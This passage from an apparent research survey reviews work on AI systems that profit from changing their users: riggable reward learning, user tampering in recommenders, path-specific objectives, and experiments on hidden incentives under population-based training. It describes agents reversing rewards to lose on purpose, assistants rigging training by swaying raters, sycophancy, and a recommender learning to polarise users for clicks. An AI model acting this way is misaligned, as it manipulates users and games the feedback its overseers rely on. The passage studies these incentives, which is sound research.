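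Suppose the parents agree and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. Now suppose the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother.

If instead each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, the process is unriggable, because each career has a chance of one half whichever parent the child asks. But the child still has some influence. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother makes banking the right career, and asking the father makes medicine the right one, so no fact about this environment determines which is right.

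This remaining influence can matter. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Either way, each colour has an even chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

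A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under both reward functions, and that the child again knows what each parent will say. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the father is better under either reward function alone, since it gives 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. In a simulated version where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither of them. It stayed undecided between the two reward functions and took the banker's reward, for an expected score of 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

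Neither parent changes in any of these cases, so riggability is a broader problem than the one in the forecast. An assistant could rig its training by making a strict rater lenient, but if it could steer its questions towards lenient raters, it could also rig its training without changing anyone.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable if the agent maximises the reward function that people would have given it had it behaved in some fixed way. They compare this to telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but this doesn't help it learn what the original would have said. However, people must specify a great deal in advance. They warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it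 will almost certainly be riggable. Training on users' continuing reactions gives people this kind of access.

### The user as part of the environment

Everitt and Hutter's paper discusses the suspicion that social media algorithms change users' emotions to collect more likes, and treats this as a possible case of reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) disagree in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, a revision of a 2021 paper. A recommender's reward function is usually a fixed rule, such as one point per click. They treat the user as part of the environment, so changing the user affects how the environment responds to the next recommendation without changing the rule.

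Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show what ordinary models of recommendation leave out. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a hidden variable, θ^T, for the user's interests. Recommendations can affect this variable, which in turn affects later clicks.

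They then define user tampering in two steps. It is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some time. A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on interests. Learnability concerns link 1, while exploitation concerns the policy that training produces and so bears on link 2. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested for exploitation by training a recommender on simulated users.

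The definition of exploitation covers policies that depend on the ability to change people, including policies that use this ability to avoid harming them. For example, a recommender might avoid clickbait because clickbait would eventually make users lose interest. If recommendations could not affect users' interests, it would have learned to show clickbait, so by the definition it exploits user tampering.

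The hidden variable is also broad. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the variable does not distinguish a change in what people want from a change in the information they have. Freitas-Groff's objection to Russell requires that distinction.

Most of the repairs for reward tampering no longer work when the user is treated as part of the environment. Three of the four designs tried on the rocks and diamonds assume that the hidden quantity the agent is learning about carries no information about what will happen next. The exception is the design in which the agent plans as if its reward function would never change. A user's interests do carry such information, because they determine what she clicks on, and the recommender's records consist largely of clicks. Removing the clicks would satisfy the assumption, but then the recommender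 could not learn which recommendations succeed. The recommender also has no fixed, correct set of interests to discover, since its recommendations may change them.

Designers could adapt the fourth design by modelling the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks the model predicts, as in *Agent Incentives*. But someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting a feed based on her old interests. Updating the model from her behaviour would bring back the original problem unless the designers could separate changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

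An assistant trained with RLHF fits the older description better, because by changing its raters it could change the next reward model that developers train on the raters' judgements.

### Removing the incentive and leaving the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a more general fix. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers train the system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, and so they don't have to specify which beliefs are good.

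Let Z be the delicate variables, a the action the system is considering, and ā a default action. Ordinary training scores a by all its consequences, including those through Z. A path-specific objective scores a as U(a, Z_ā), the return a would bring if Z developed as it would under ā.

For the invented user, showing five disliked items and then 25 others produces 18 expected clicks over 30 recommendations. The path-specific score for this sequence is 0.5 + 25 × 0.4 = 10.5, because it uses her original tastes throughout. Showing only liked items scores 12, so a recommender that maximizes the path-specific score has no incentive to change her tastes.

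The paper's example is an agent on its way to an ice-cream cone. The long route earns 1, because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It therefore responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

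Removing the incentive does not guarantee that people stay the same. When Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on a simulated recommender, the simulated users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. They would have drifted even with random recommendations, because the simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender showed them the same topics more often and so changed them faster. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues say this condition could fail for real users if the content that most interests someone with her present views would also radicalise her.

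An assistant rewarded for agreeing with a user can make the user more confident in a false belief as a side effect. A path-specific objective would not prevent this either, because the reward for agreeing does not depend on what the user believes later.

The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Experiments alone cannot identify the effects it needs beyond a single step, so designers must add causal assumptions. They must also observe at least part of the user's state of mind and choose a default for comparison.

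### Why "do not change the user" is not enough

These repairs assume that a system should not benefit from changing people. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues questioned whether any simple rule of this kind gives acceptable results. They used a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which extends the usual states and actions of reinforcement learning with a set of possible states of mind, θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions can move a person from one state of mind to another.

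In the main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state of mind, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the theories have influenced him, he rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so influencing him is not worthwhile.

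Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the original one. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. With this result, they go further than the diagrams and show that link 1 holds under stated conditions. In such cases, even the small gains that Freitas-Groff expected would create the incentive over a long enough horizon.

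The paper compares eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. It also uses the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want now but will want once she is energised. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. The table assumes that both begin uninfluenced and that at least three steps count.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Does the system influence Bob and Diana? | Main weakness |
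|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Yes | It can pay to turn people into more generous judges |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | It can lock in the preferences people started with |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No | It gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
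| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that the system leaves their natural development unchanged | No | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with later steps ignored | No | Influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait, remains attractive |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | The designers must decide which version is right |
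| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | No | It often permits only inaction |

Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only these numbers can do both, because the numbers are the same for both people. A fuller description of how each person came to change might distinguish the cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information in practice.

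The row for initial reward also shows a weakness in Hibbard's 2012 proposal to judge future lives by people's present values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate it if he became one. A system that maximises his initial preferences changes him by pushing him to become a poet, and keeps him at it however miserable he is.

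The rule "do not change the user" could mean keeping her preferences as they are. A system with that goal might work against a friend's good argument or her own second thoughts. The rule could instead mean that she should develop exactly as she would have without the system. That would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot, and it would stop the system from preventing bad changes that were going to happen anyway.

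ParetoUD is meant to permit some influence without deciding which version of a person is right. In the authors' example, Taylor cannot choose between becoming a cook and a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's different selves have no such agreement, and neither do Diana's. The rule therefore permits only inaction for them, which keeps the system from leading Bob to conspiracy theories but also means that Diana stays on the couch.

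## Tests of whether training uncovers an incentive to change users

A proof that a system would gain by changing people does not settle link 2, because training may never find the behaviour that brings the gain. Krueger and colleagues published the first experiments designed to check this in 2020. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, presented an early version. The researchers wrote two tiny artificial problems, then a simple simulation of a news site. In each artificial problem, a system could score well either in the intended way or by changing the problem itself.

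### Shifts that a system causes in its own data

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, the weather causes the shift, not the predictor. But a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data if it works, because fewer crashes happen. That change is good, so such shifts are not bad in themselves.

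Let x be the user who visits a news site and y the article she clicks on. The site can shift P(x), the mix of people who visit, or P(y | x), what a given user clicks on. Only a shift in P(y | x) can mean the site has reshaped its users.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it is present but the learning method does not reveal it. For example, a model would score better on its test set, the data that developers hold back to measure its accuracy, if it fitted the test answers. Developers keep those answers out of training, so the model can't learn to fit them. Making a recommender myopic hides the incentive to change users in much the same way. Developers may rely on this protection without knowing it, and then remove it with a change to the training procedure that looks harmless.

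### Paying now for an easier problem later

In the supervised learning test, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, with no information to go on. y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance is sσ², where s is a hidden state equal to 0 or 1, so y₁ is exactly 0 when s = 0. The score is the squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers is 0.

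The loophole is that the learner's prediction for y₂ determines s at the next step. If the prediction is above 0.5, s will be 0, and otherwise it will be 1. The expected squared error from predicting c for y₂ is 1 + c², so predicting just above 0.5 instead of 0 raises the error from 1 to about 1.25. But it also lowers the expected error on y₁ at the next step from σ² to 0. A learner that always does this has an expected error of about 1.25 per step instead of 1 + σ², which is an improvement if σ² is more than 0.25. If σ² were 1, for example, the error would fall from 2 to about 1.25.

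Gradient descent, the standard training method, should not lead to this. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and the current error on y₂ is always smallest when the prediction is 0. The benefit comes one step later, as a lower error on y₁, and gradient descent does not account for the earlier prediction's effect on that error.

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It cannot observe that move. Its rewards are:

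| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more reward now than cooperating, whatever it did before. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner on its immediate reward alone, which should make it defect. Despite its label, cooperation counts as failing the test, because the learner has given up reward now to put itself in a better position later, as a recommender would if it gave up clicks to change a user.

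Learners with ordinary training almost never failed either test.

### How an outer loop can undo myopia

Krueger and colleagues then added a second level of training without changing the scores. They used population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues developed at DeepMind to automatically choose training settings, such as the size of each learning step (*Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, 2017). The algorithm trains many models in parallel. From time to time, it replaces the weights and settings of weak models with those of stronger ones, alters the settings at random, and continues training.

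The method lets developers select models by a measure that gradient descent cannot optimise directly. Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, used it to select translation models by a standard score of translation quality. An inner loop adjusts each model step by step, and an outer loop compares the results and selects which models to keep. The outer loop may select for behaviour that the inner loop discourages.

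In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, the outer loop replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% after every interval, which was a fixed number of inner steps. It ranked learners only by their scores on the interval's last step. If an interval lasts ten steps, a learner that has been cooperating will probably earn 0 on the last one, while one that has been defecting will probably earn −1/2. The outer loop then copies the cooperator, even though the inner loop pushed both learners towards defecting at every step. Some learners cooperate at the start because their initial tendencies are random. About two thirds start with a probability of cooperating between 27% and 73%.

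Many learners in large populations failed both tests. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

The outer loop works on a longer timescale than the inner loop, but this cannot fully explain the failures, because learners also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues proposed that selection also exploits a correlation between cooperation and reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its present reward tends to be higher. Selection can therefore favour cooperators without measuring the effects of any action.

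They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, with selection after every step. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and selection copies it over a second learner. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. The copy therefore replaces the original, which changes nothing because both defect. By the reward table, both earn −1/2 on the following step while the remaining cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors and defection does not take over.

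The researchers ran two further experiments to distinguish between the explanations. In one, the outer loop was a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval. Learners now cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as the timescale explanation predicts.

The other experiment used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning here keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action. The learner usually takes the action with the higher average, but acts at random 10% of the time. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which gives a reward of −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which gives 0, so its average for cooperating can be at least as high as its average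 for defecting.

In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Its preference shifts back and forth because the payoff for defecting depends on its previous move. An occasional defection after repeated cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the average payoff for defecting until the learner switches to it. Repeated defection then yields −1/2 each time, and the average falls again. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, 10 ended in mostly cooperative play, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

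The learner learned to cooperate only from a contrived starting point. The researchers gave it a false memory of having defected twice in a row and earned −1/2, and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without these steps, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner can be myopic by design and still behave as if later rewards mattered, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

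### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of an environment, and the algorithm rotates them among the copies after every step. A learner that cooperates improves the next reward in its current copy, but a different learner collects that reward. Under population-based training, cooperating also puts the learner at a disadvantage, because selection compares it with the learner it helped.

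In both tests, context swapping reduced failures nearly to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learners from settling into mostly cooperative play.

These results meet a demanding standard of evidence for link 2. The behaviour became more common under a particular kind of training, and mostly disappeared when the experimenters gave the behaviour's later benefits to a different learner. But the learners changed a variable in a program, and the effect was immediate, certain and large. They did not have to discover which of thousands of articles would change a person over several months.

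### The toy news site

The news simulation is closer to the original worry, though Krueger and colleagues describe it as "an extremely crude representation of reality". It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article she will choose and places one at the top of the page. The network is trained only to predict her choice.

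After her visit, the loyalty of her user type changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, which affects how often that type visits in future. The type's interest in that kind of article also rises by a fixed amount, and the program then rescales all the type's interests so that a gain in one lowers the others. The recommender therefore changes its users whatever it recommends, and the experiment tests whether an outer loop makes it change them faster or further.

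The researchers used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site and the same initial users, and ran 20 trials. In the version with an outer loop, the loop selected networks by accuracy every ten steps. They left out the random changes to settings, so the outer loop only copied successful networks.

With selection, accuracy rose faster and reached a higher level. Both the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. One type of user typically dominated the site after a few hundred steps. Much of the change in the simulation therefore came from shifts in who visited, rather than in anyone's tastes.

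Selection might increase these shifts without uncovering any incentive. A network that learns faster makes more confident predictions, shows each user a narrower range of articles and so changes her interests faster as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same accuracy. The selected networks caused less shift than the ordinary ones below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can use the incentive that selection reveals.

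This comparison helps, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of skill here because it also rises when users become more predictable. The selected networks also improved faster, so they may have reached the lower levels of accuracy before their users had drifted far, which could explain why they caused less shift at those levels.

Context swapping, which could have provided a sharper test, did not noticeably reduce the speed or extent of the shifts under population-based training. It mainly made learning harder for networks without selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this simulation, because the copies of the site drift apart and a network that predicts well in one may predict badly in another. Their explanation is plausible, but the news experiment still lacks the evidence that made the smaller tests convincing. Either swapping failed to remove the benefit of changing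 users, or something other than that benefit caused the extra shift.

The result also held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and the site's mix of users could change faster than their interests. The authors suggest that when interests change too quickly, the prediction task becomes too unstable for selection to take advantage of the shift.

In real systems, too, developers cannot tell whether a system will exploit its influence on people from its score alone, or from the myopia of each training step. They also have to look at everything that selects among trained models. The experiments do not estimate how easily people change, because the researchers wrote that into the program. Nor are they needed to explain simple sycophancy, which a myopic learner can find without an outer loop.

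### Release and retraining as an outer loop

Companies that build assistants train candidate versions, try them on users (as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o), and build later versions on those that did well. This resembles an outer loop, although companies don't usually train hundreds of copies that replace one another every few steps. It might reward a version for changing users even if no single training run does. Krueger and colleagues did not test this in their experiments, so it remains an analogy.

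User tests differ from the selection in those experiments in ways that should weaken the effect. They are typically much shorter than the life of the system. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) also points out that when a company first tries a new algorithm, that algorithm has not yet changed the mix of users. Suppose a company gives half its users version A and half version B for two weeks. Both groups start with habits formed under the previous version, so those habits favour neither candidate. If A slowly makes people easier to please, the test will end before most of the benefit appears. And if the company reshuffles its users before the next test, many of the people A has changed will get the rival version, much as in context swapping.

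Using a greedy recommender offers less protection when the measure of success covers a long period. Carroll and colleagues showed that repeated retraining on such a measure can make even a greedy recommender far-sighted. They suggest that the system's effective horizon is the longest one in the measures it optimises. A system selected for session length would then have a horizon of one session, while one selected for keeping users active months later would have a much longer horizon.

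The closest experiment on language models is in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, by Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). It imitates a process in which people publish the model outputs they find useful and developers later train new models on text from the web. The researchers had a small language model attempt 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program discarded the wrong solutions, and the researchers trained the next generation of the model on the correct ones, including those from earlier generations. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in two kinds of puzzle and by 401% in the third.

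Most of the improvement came from the filtering. In a block-stacking puzzle, the original model solved 52 tasks on average and the fifth generation solved 154. Without filtering, the fifth generation solved only 79, although it had trained on 4,017 solutions instead of 356.

Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. Give each output yᵢ to a prompt xᵢ a reward Rᵢ of 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 if not. For N outputs, the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE changes the model in the direction

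(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives that output, and ∇ indicates how to adjust the model to raise it. Discarded outputs contribute nothing to the sum. What remains points in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept outputs alone. People who choose which outputs to share can therefore act as a reward function, although nobody wrote one down, and the authors warn that this hidden reward could work against a model's safety training.

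This supports half of the analogy, that release and retraining can act as an outer loop with its own reward, but it does not test whether such a loop would uncover an incentive to change users. The filter was a fixed program that checked each solution separately, so no output could make it more likely to accept the next one. Testing link 2 this way would require judges whose standards the model can change, and enough generations for the changed standards to affect which outputs are kept.

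## Simulated recommenders and simulated users

Researchers who simulate users have to choose a rule for how those users change. On the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues built, for example, seeing an article on a topic always raised a user's interest in that topic. Researchers who ran other simulations between 2019 and 2022 chose quite different rules. The rule often determined in advance whether a recommender could change users, and what kind of recommender would do it.

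### Interests that feed on themselves

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied users whose interest in an item grows when they click on it and shrinks when they ignore it. They write μ_t(a) for a user's interest in item a at step t, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. A feedback loop is degenerate if her interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. If μ_t stands for the whole list of her interests, the loop is *weakly* degenerate when, with probability 1,

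lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞,

and *strongly* degenerate when the ordinary limit is infinite. In the weak case, her interests keep reaching new extremes but may come back in between. In the strong case, they leave for good.

The paper first considers a recommender that shows one item forever, to separate the user's part from the recommender's. Given a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy follows if there is some level above which the user's interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires a maximum size for each step, and that interest on average rises when it is very high and falls when it is very low.

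Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild, but the weak kind is less alarming than it sounds. Even a person whose interest usually returns to normal can meet its condition, because in unlimited time a long enough run of chance events will push her interest past any level.

In a simpler version of the model, without randomness, the same recommendations can affect two people very differently. Each time a person sees the item, her interest μ becomes (1 + k)μ + b, where k and b vary from person to person. If her interest starts at 2, with k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, it is almost exactly 1 after 50 showings and stays there. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, it is about 118 after 50 showings and still growing.

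The researchers then simulated one user and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed her five items, and she clicked on each with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is her interest in the item. Clicking on an item raised her interest in it by δ, and ignoring it lowered her interest by δ. With δ = 0.01, an item that starts at an interest of 1 gets clicks 73% of the time at first and about 95% of the time after about 275 showings. The changed user therefore clicks more, so links 3 and 4 hold for such items by construction.

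The steps were random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowered the simulated user's interest, as if she had tired of the item. For those items, the rule keeps pulling interest back towards zero, so the paper is wrong to state that interest in every item runs to an extreme under this rule.

They compared five recommenders:

- one that picked items at random
- an "oracle" that had the user's exact current interests and showed her the five highest
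- an "optimal oracle" that had the step sizes and showed the five items with the largest
- a bandit using Thompson sampling, which draws at random from its current estimates of how appealing each item is
- a bandit using upper confidence bounds, which favours items it has rarely shown.

The optimal oracle drove interests to extremes fastest, followed by the oracle, two bandit algorithms (Thompson sampling, then upper confidence bounds) and, far behind, random selection. All but the random recommender soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items. The oracle and the two bandits chose items only for immediate clicks, and the user's interests changed as a side effect.

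The optimal oracle is a weaker example of a manipulative recommender than its name suggests. Jiang and colleagues write that it maximises both long-term clicks and the speed of degeneration, but in their results it also sharply reduced interest in some items, and users do not click on items they have come to hate.

Exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is still uncertain, is a possible remedy for narrowing, but a small amount can make it worse. When the researchers added a little noise to the oracle's choices, interests degenerated faster, because the random choices included items with larger steps than those the oracle would otherwise have kept showing. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

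Their other remedy was to keep adding items. If the pool grows more slowly than linearly with time, the recommender must show some item infinitely often. Over 10,000 steps, random selection stopped degenerating when the pool grew from 100 items to 600, and upper confidence bounds nearly stopped. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, or about 50,000 in total. Neither oracle stopped degenerating at any growth rate the researchers tried.

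This may not be reassuring about large platforms, even though they constantly add new items, because the model treats interest in each item as independent of interest in every other. The paper lists this as a limitation. If every video about a conspiracy theory strengthens a taste for conspiracy theories in general, adding new videos on the subject does not protect users.

Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook reached a similar result with a similar rule in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021). They assumed that users drift slightly towards recommendations that suit them and away from those that don't. They proved that such a user's preferences never settle, so a category the user only slightly prefers can take up more and more of the feed. The effect was stronger when the ranking was less random.

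They also ran an experiment on a real video service, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who regularly saw many of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%. If heavy exposure had made these users easier to please, one would expect engagement to fall. This was a single experiment on one kind of content, but it is a reason not to assume that amplifying users' tastes increases engagement.

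*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy and Nair, 2024) models people who are drawn to an item because it is recommended, whether or not they liked it at first. In this model, algorithms that explore less can polarise users.

A feed can also narrow without any change in its users. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) started with real film ratings, then simulated viewers who accepted every recommendation and gave it exactly the rating the system had predicted. They retrained the system on those ratings and repeated the process. After ten rounds of 100 films each, the average distance between recommended films, measured by how well descriptive tags such as "futuristic" fitted them, had fallen to 6.30, from 6.75 before the viewers started using the system. One viewer's recommendations, varied at first,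 were mostly science fiction and war films by round 40. The simulated viewers had no tastes that could change, so a narrowing feed is not by itself evidence that a recommender has changed its users.

### Showing people what they dislike

For their experiment on user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans used nearly the opposite rule. Their simulated users become more partisan when they see articles from the other side, and don't change when they see articles they like.

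In each episode, a recommender offers one user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click. There are five types of user, with these initial probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
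| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies her probability of clicking on later left-wing articles by a "polarisation factor", and the reverse holds for right-wing users. The paper's appendix defines this factor as a random number that averages above 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side. The probabilities never fall, and articles don't affect centrist users. The rule is based on research in which heavy exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised, though Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their version as greatly simplified.

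Tampering can increase total clicks under this rule. Suppose the factor is always 1.055. Showing a strong left-wing user twelve right-wing articles then raises the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. Those twelve articles get only 1.2 clicks on average, but the other 18, all left-wing, then get 13.5. The total of 14.7 is more than the 12 clicks that 30 left-wing articles would get.

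The recommender used Q-learning, this time counting later clicks at almost full value. It could see only how many articles it had shown the user from each source and how many of them she had clicked on, not her type.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing articles and used the clicks to identify the type of user. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half, it mostly showed them the left-wing articles they had become keener on. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, with left and right reversed.

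The recommender simply showed centrist articles to centrists. This exception is the best evidence in the experiment for link 2, because the recommender gave up early clicks only with users it could change. The strategy also carried over to users who were not in its training, including an extremely left-wing one who began by clicking on half of all left-wing articles and 5% of the rest. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender several times, and it learned the same strategy each time, with small variations.

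However, a much cruder policy earned about as much. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a fair point about link 2 here, as they think this makes the result more worrying because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy although safer ones were about as good.

The same finding has the opposite implication for link 1, because deliberate tampering brought little extra reward even in a simulated world whose rules favoured it. The arithmetic above exaggerates the gain, since it assumes that the recommender knows from the start which side the user is on. The actual learner had to spend part of its 30 articles finding out. A company that used the crude policy instead would have lost little. The crude policy would still do some harm, because about three of its ten random articles would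 come from the opposing side.

Freitas-Groff had argued that any gain from changing people would be too small to distinguish from noise. In this experiment the gain was small but the algorithm still detected it, under unusually easy conditions. It could practise on as many simulated people as it needed, and they came in five types that always reacted by the same rule. The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy given enough training. Commercial systems rely on neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which strategies succeed in this simulation than about which ones a large platform's software would learn.

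### Myopic recommenders and people who adapt

The two rules have opposite implications for whether a short horizon protects users. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, a recommender that already had information on a left-wing user's tastes and optimised only for the next click would show her left-wing articles and leave her unchanged. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the same behaviour drives interests to extremes. Showing her articles she dislikes would be pointless in that model, because interest in one item has no effect on interest in another.

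Carroll and colleagues used a third rule, in which people adapt to what they expect to be offered. Their full paper appeared in 2022, but they had already warned in a short version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), that myopic systems can also cause undesirable shifts.

Carroll and colleagues' simulation represents both preferences and items as directions on a circle. One stretch of the circle might run from sensationalised news to dry journalism, an example from their conference slides. The engagement value of an item is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preference, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. At each step, the user sees a feed, picks an item, and comes to expect that future feeds will contain more of whatever was most common in this one. She then tends to move towards preferences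 that such feeds would satisfy, though she still gives 90% of the weight to her current ones. A reader of dry journalism whose feed fills up with sensational stories would slowly come to enjoy them.

The researchers also made the simulated users more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. If a feed contains equal amounts of items that match a user's preference exactly and items at a right angle to it, she picks a matching item 73% of the time when her preference is at 80 degrees and 98% of the time when it is at 270 degrees. A recommender can therefore earn more from her at 270 degrees. The simulated users' preferences started at around 130 degrees.

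A long-horizon recommender pushed most of the simulated users into the more predictable region. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to give it an incentive to do so, and they warn that real settings may not provide one. More surprisingly, the myopic recommender also moved users in that direction, although less strongly. With random feeds, users drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees.

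Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that removing the incentive to change simulated users' preferences did not stop those preferences from drifting. This suggests that a short horizon may not be a sufficient safeguard, even for an assistant whose training rewards only single answers.

### Safe shifts and natural shifts

To judge how bad such changes are, Carroll and colleagues proposed comparing them with "safe shifts", changes in preferences that designers trust not to be especially harmful. The list of safe shifts need not be complete, because a change that differs greatly from everything on it is a reason to investigate and may turn out to be fine.

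They used two candidates. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, she undergoes the natural preference shifts that occur with random feeds. Ideally, the comparison would be with a person who could see and take in all the available content, but no such person exists.

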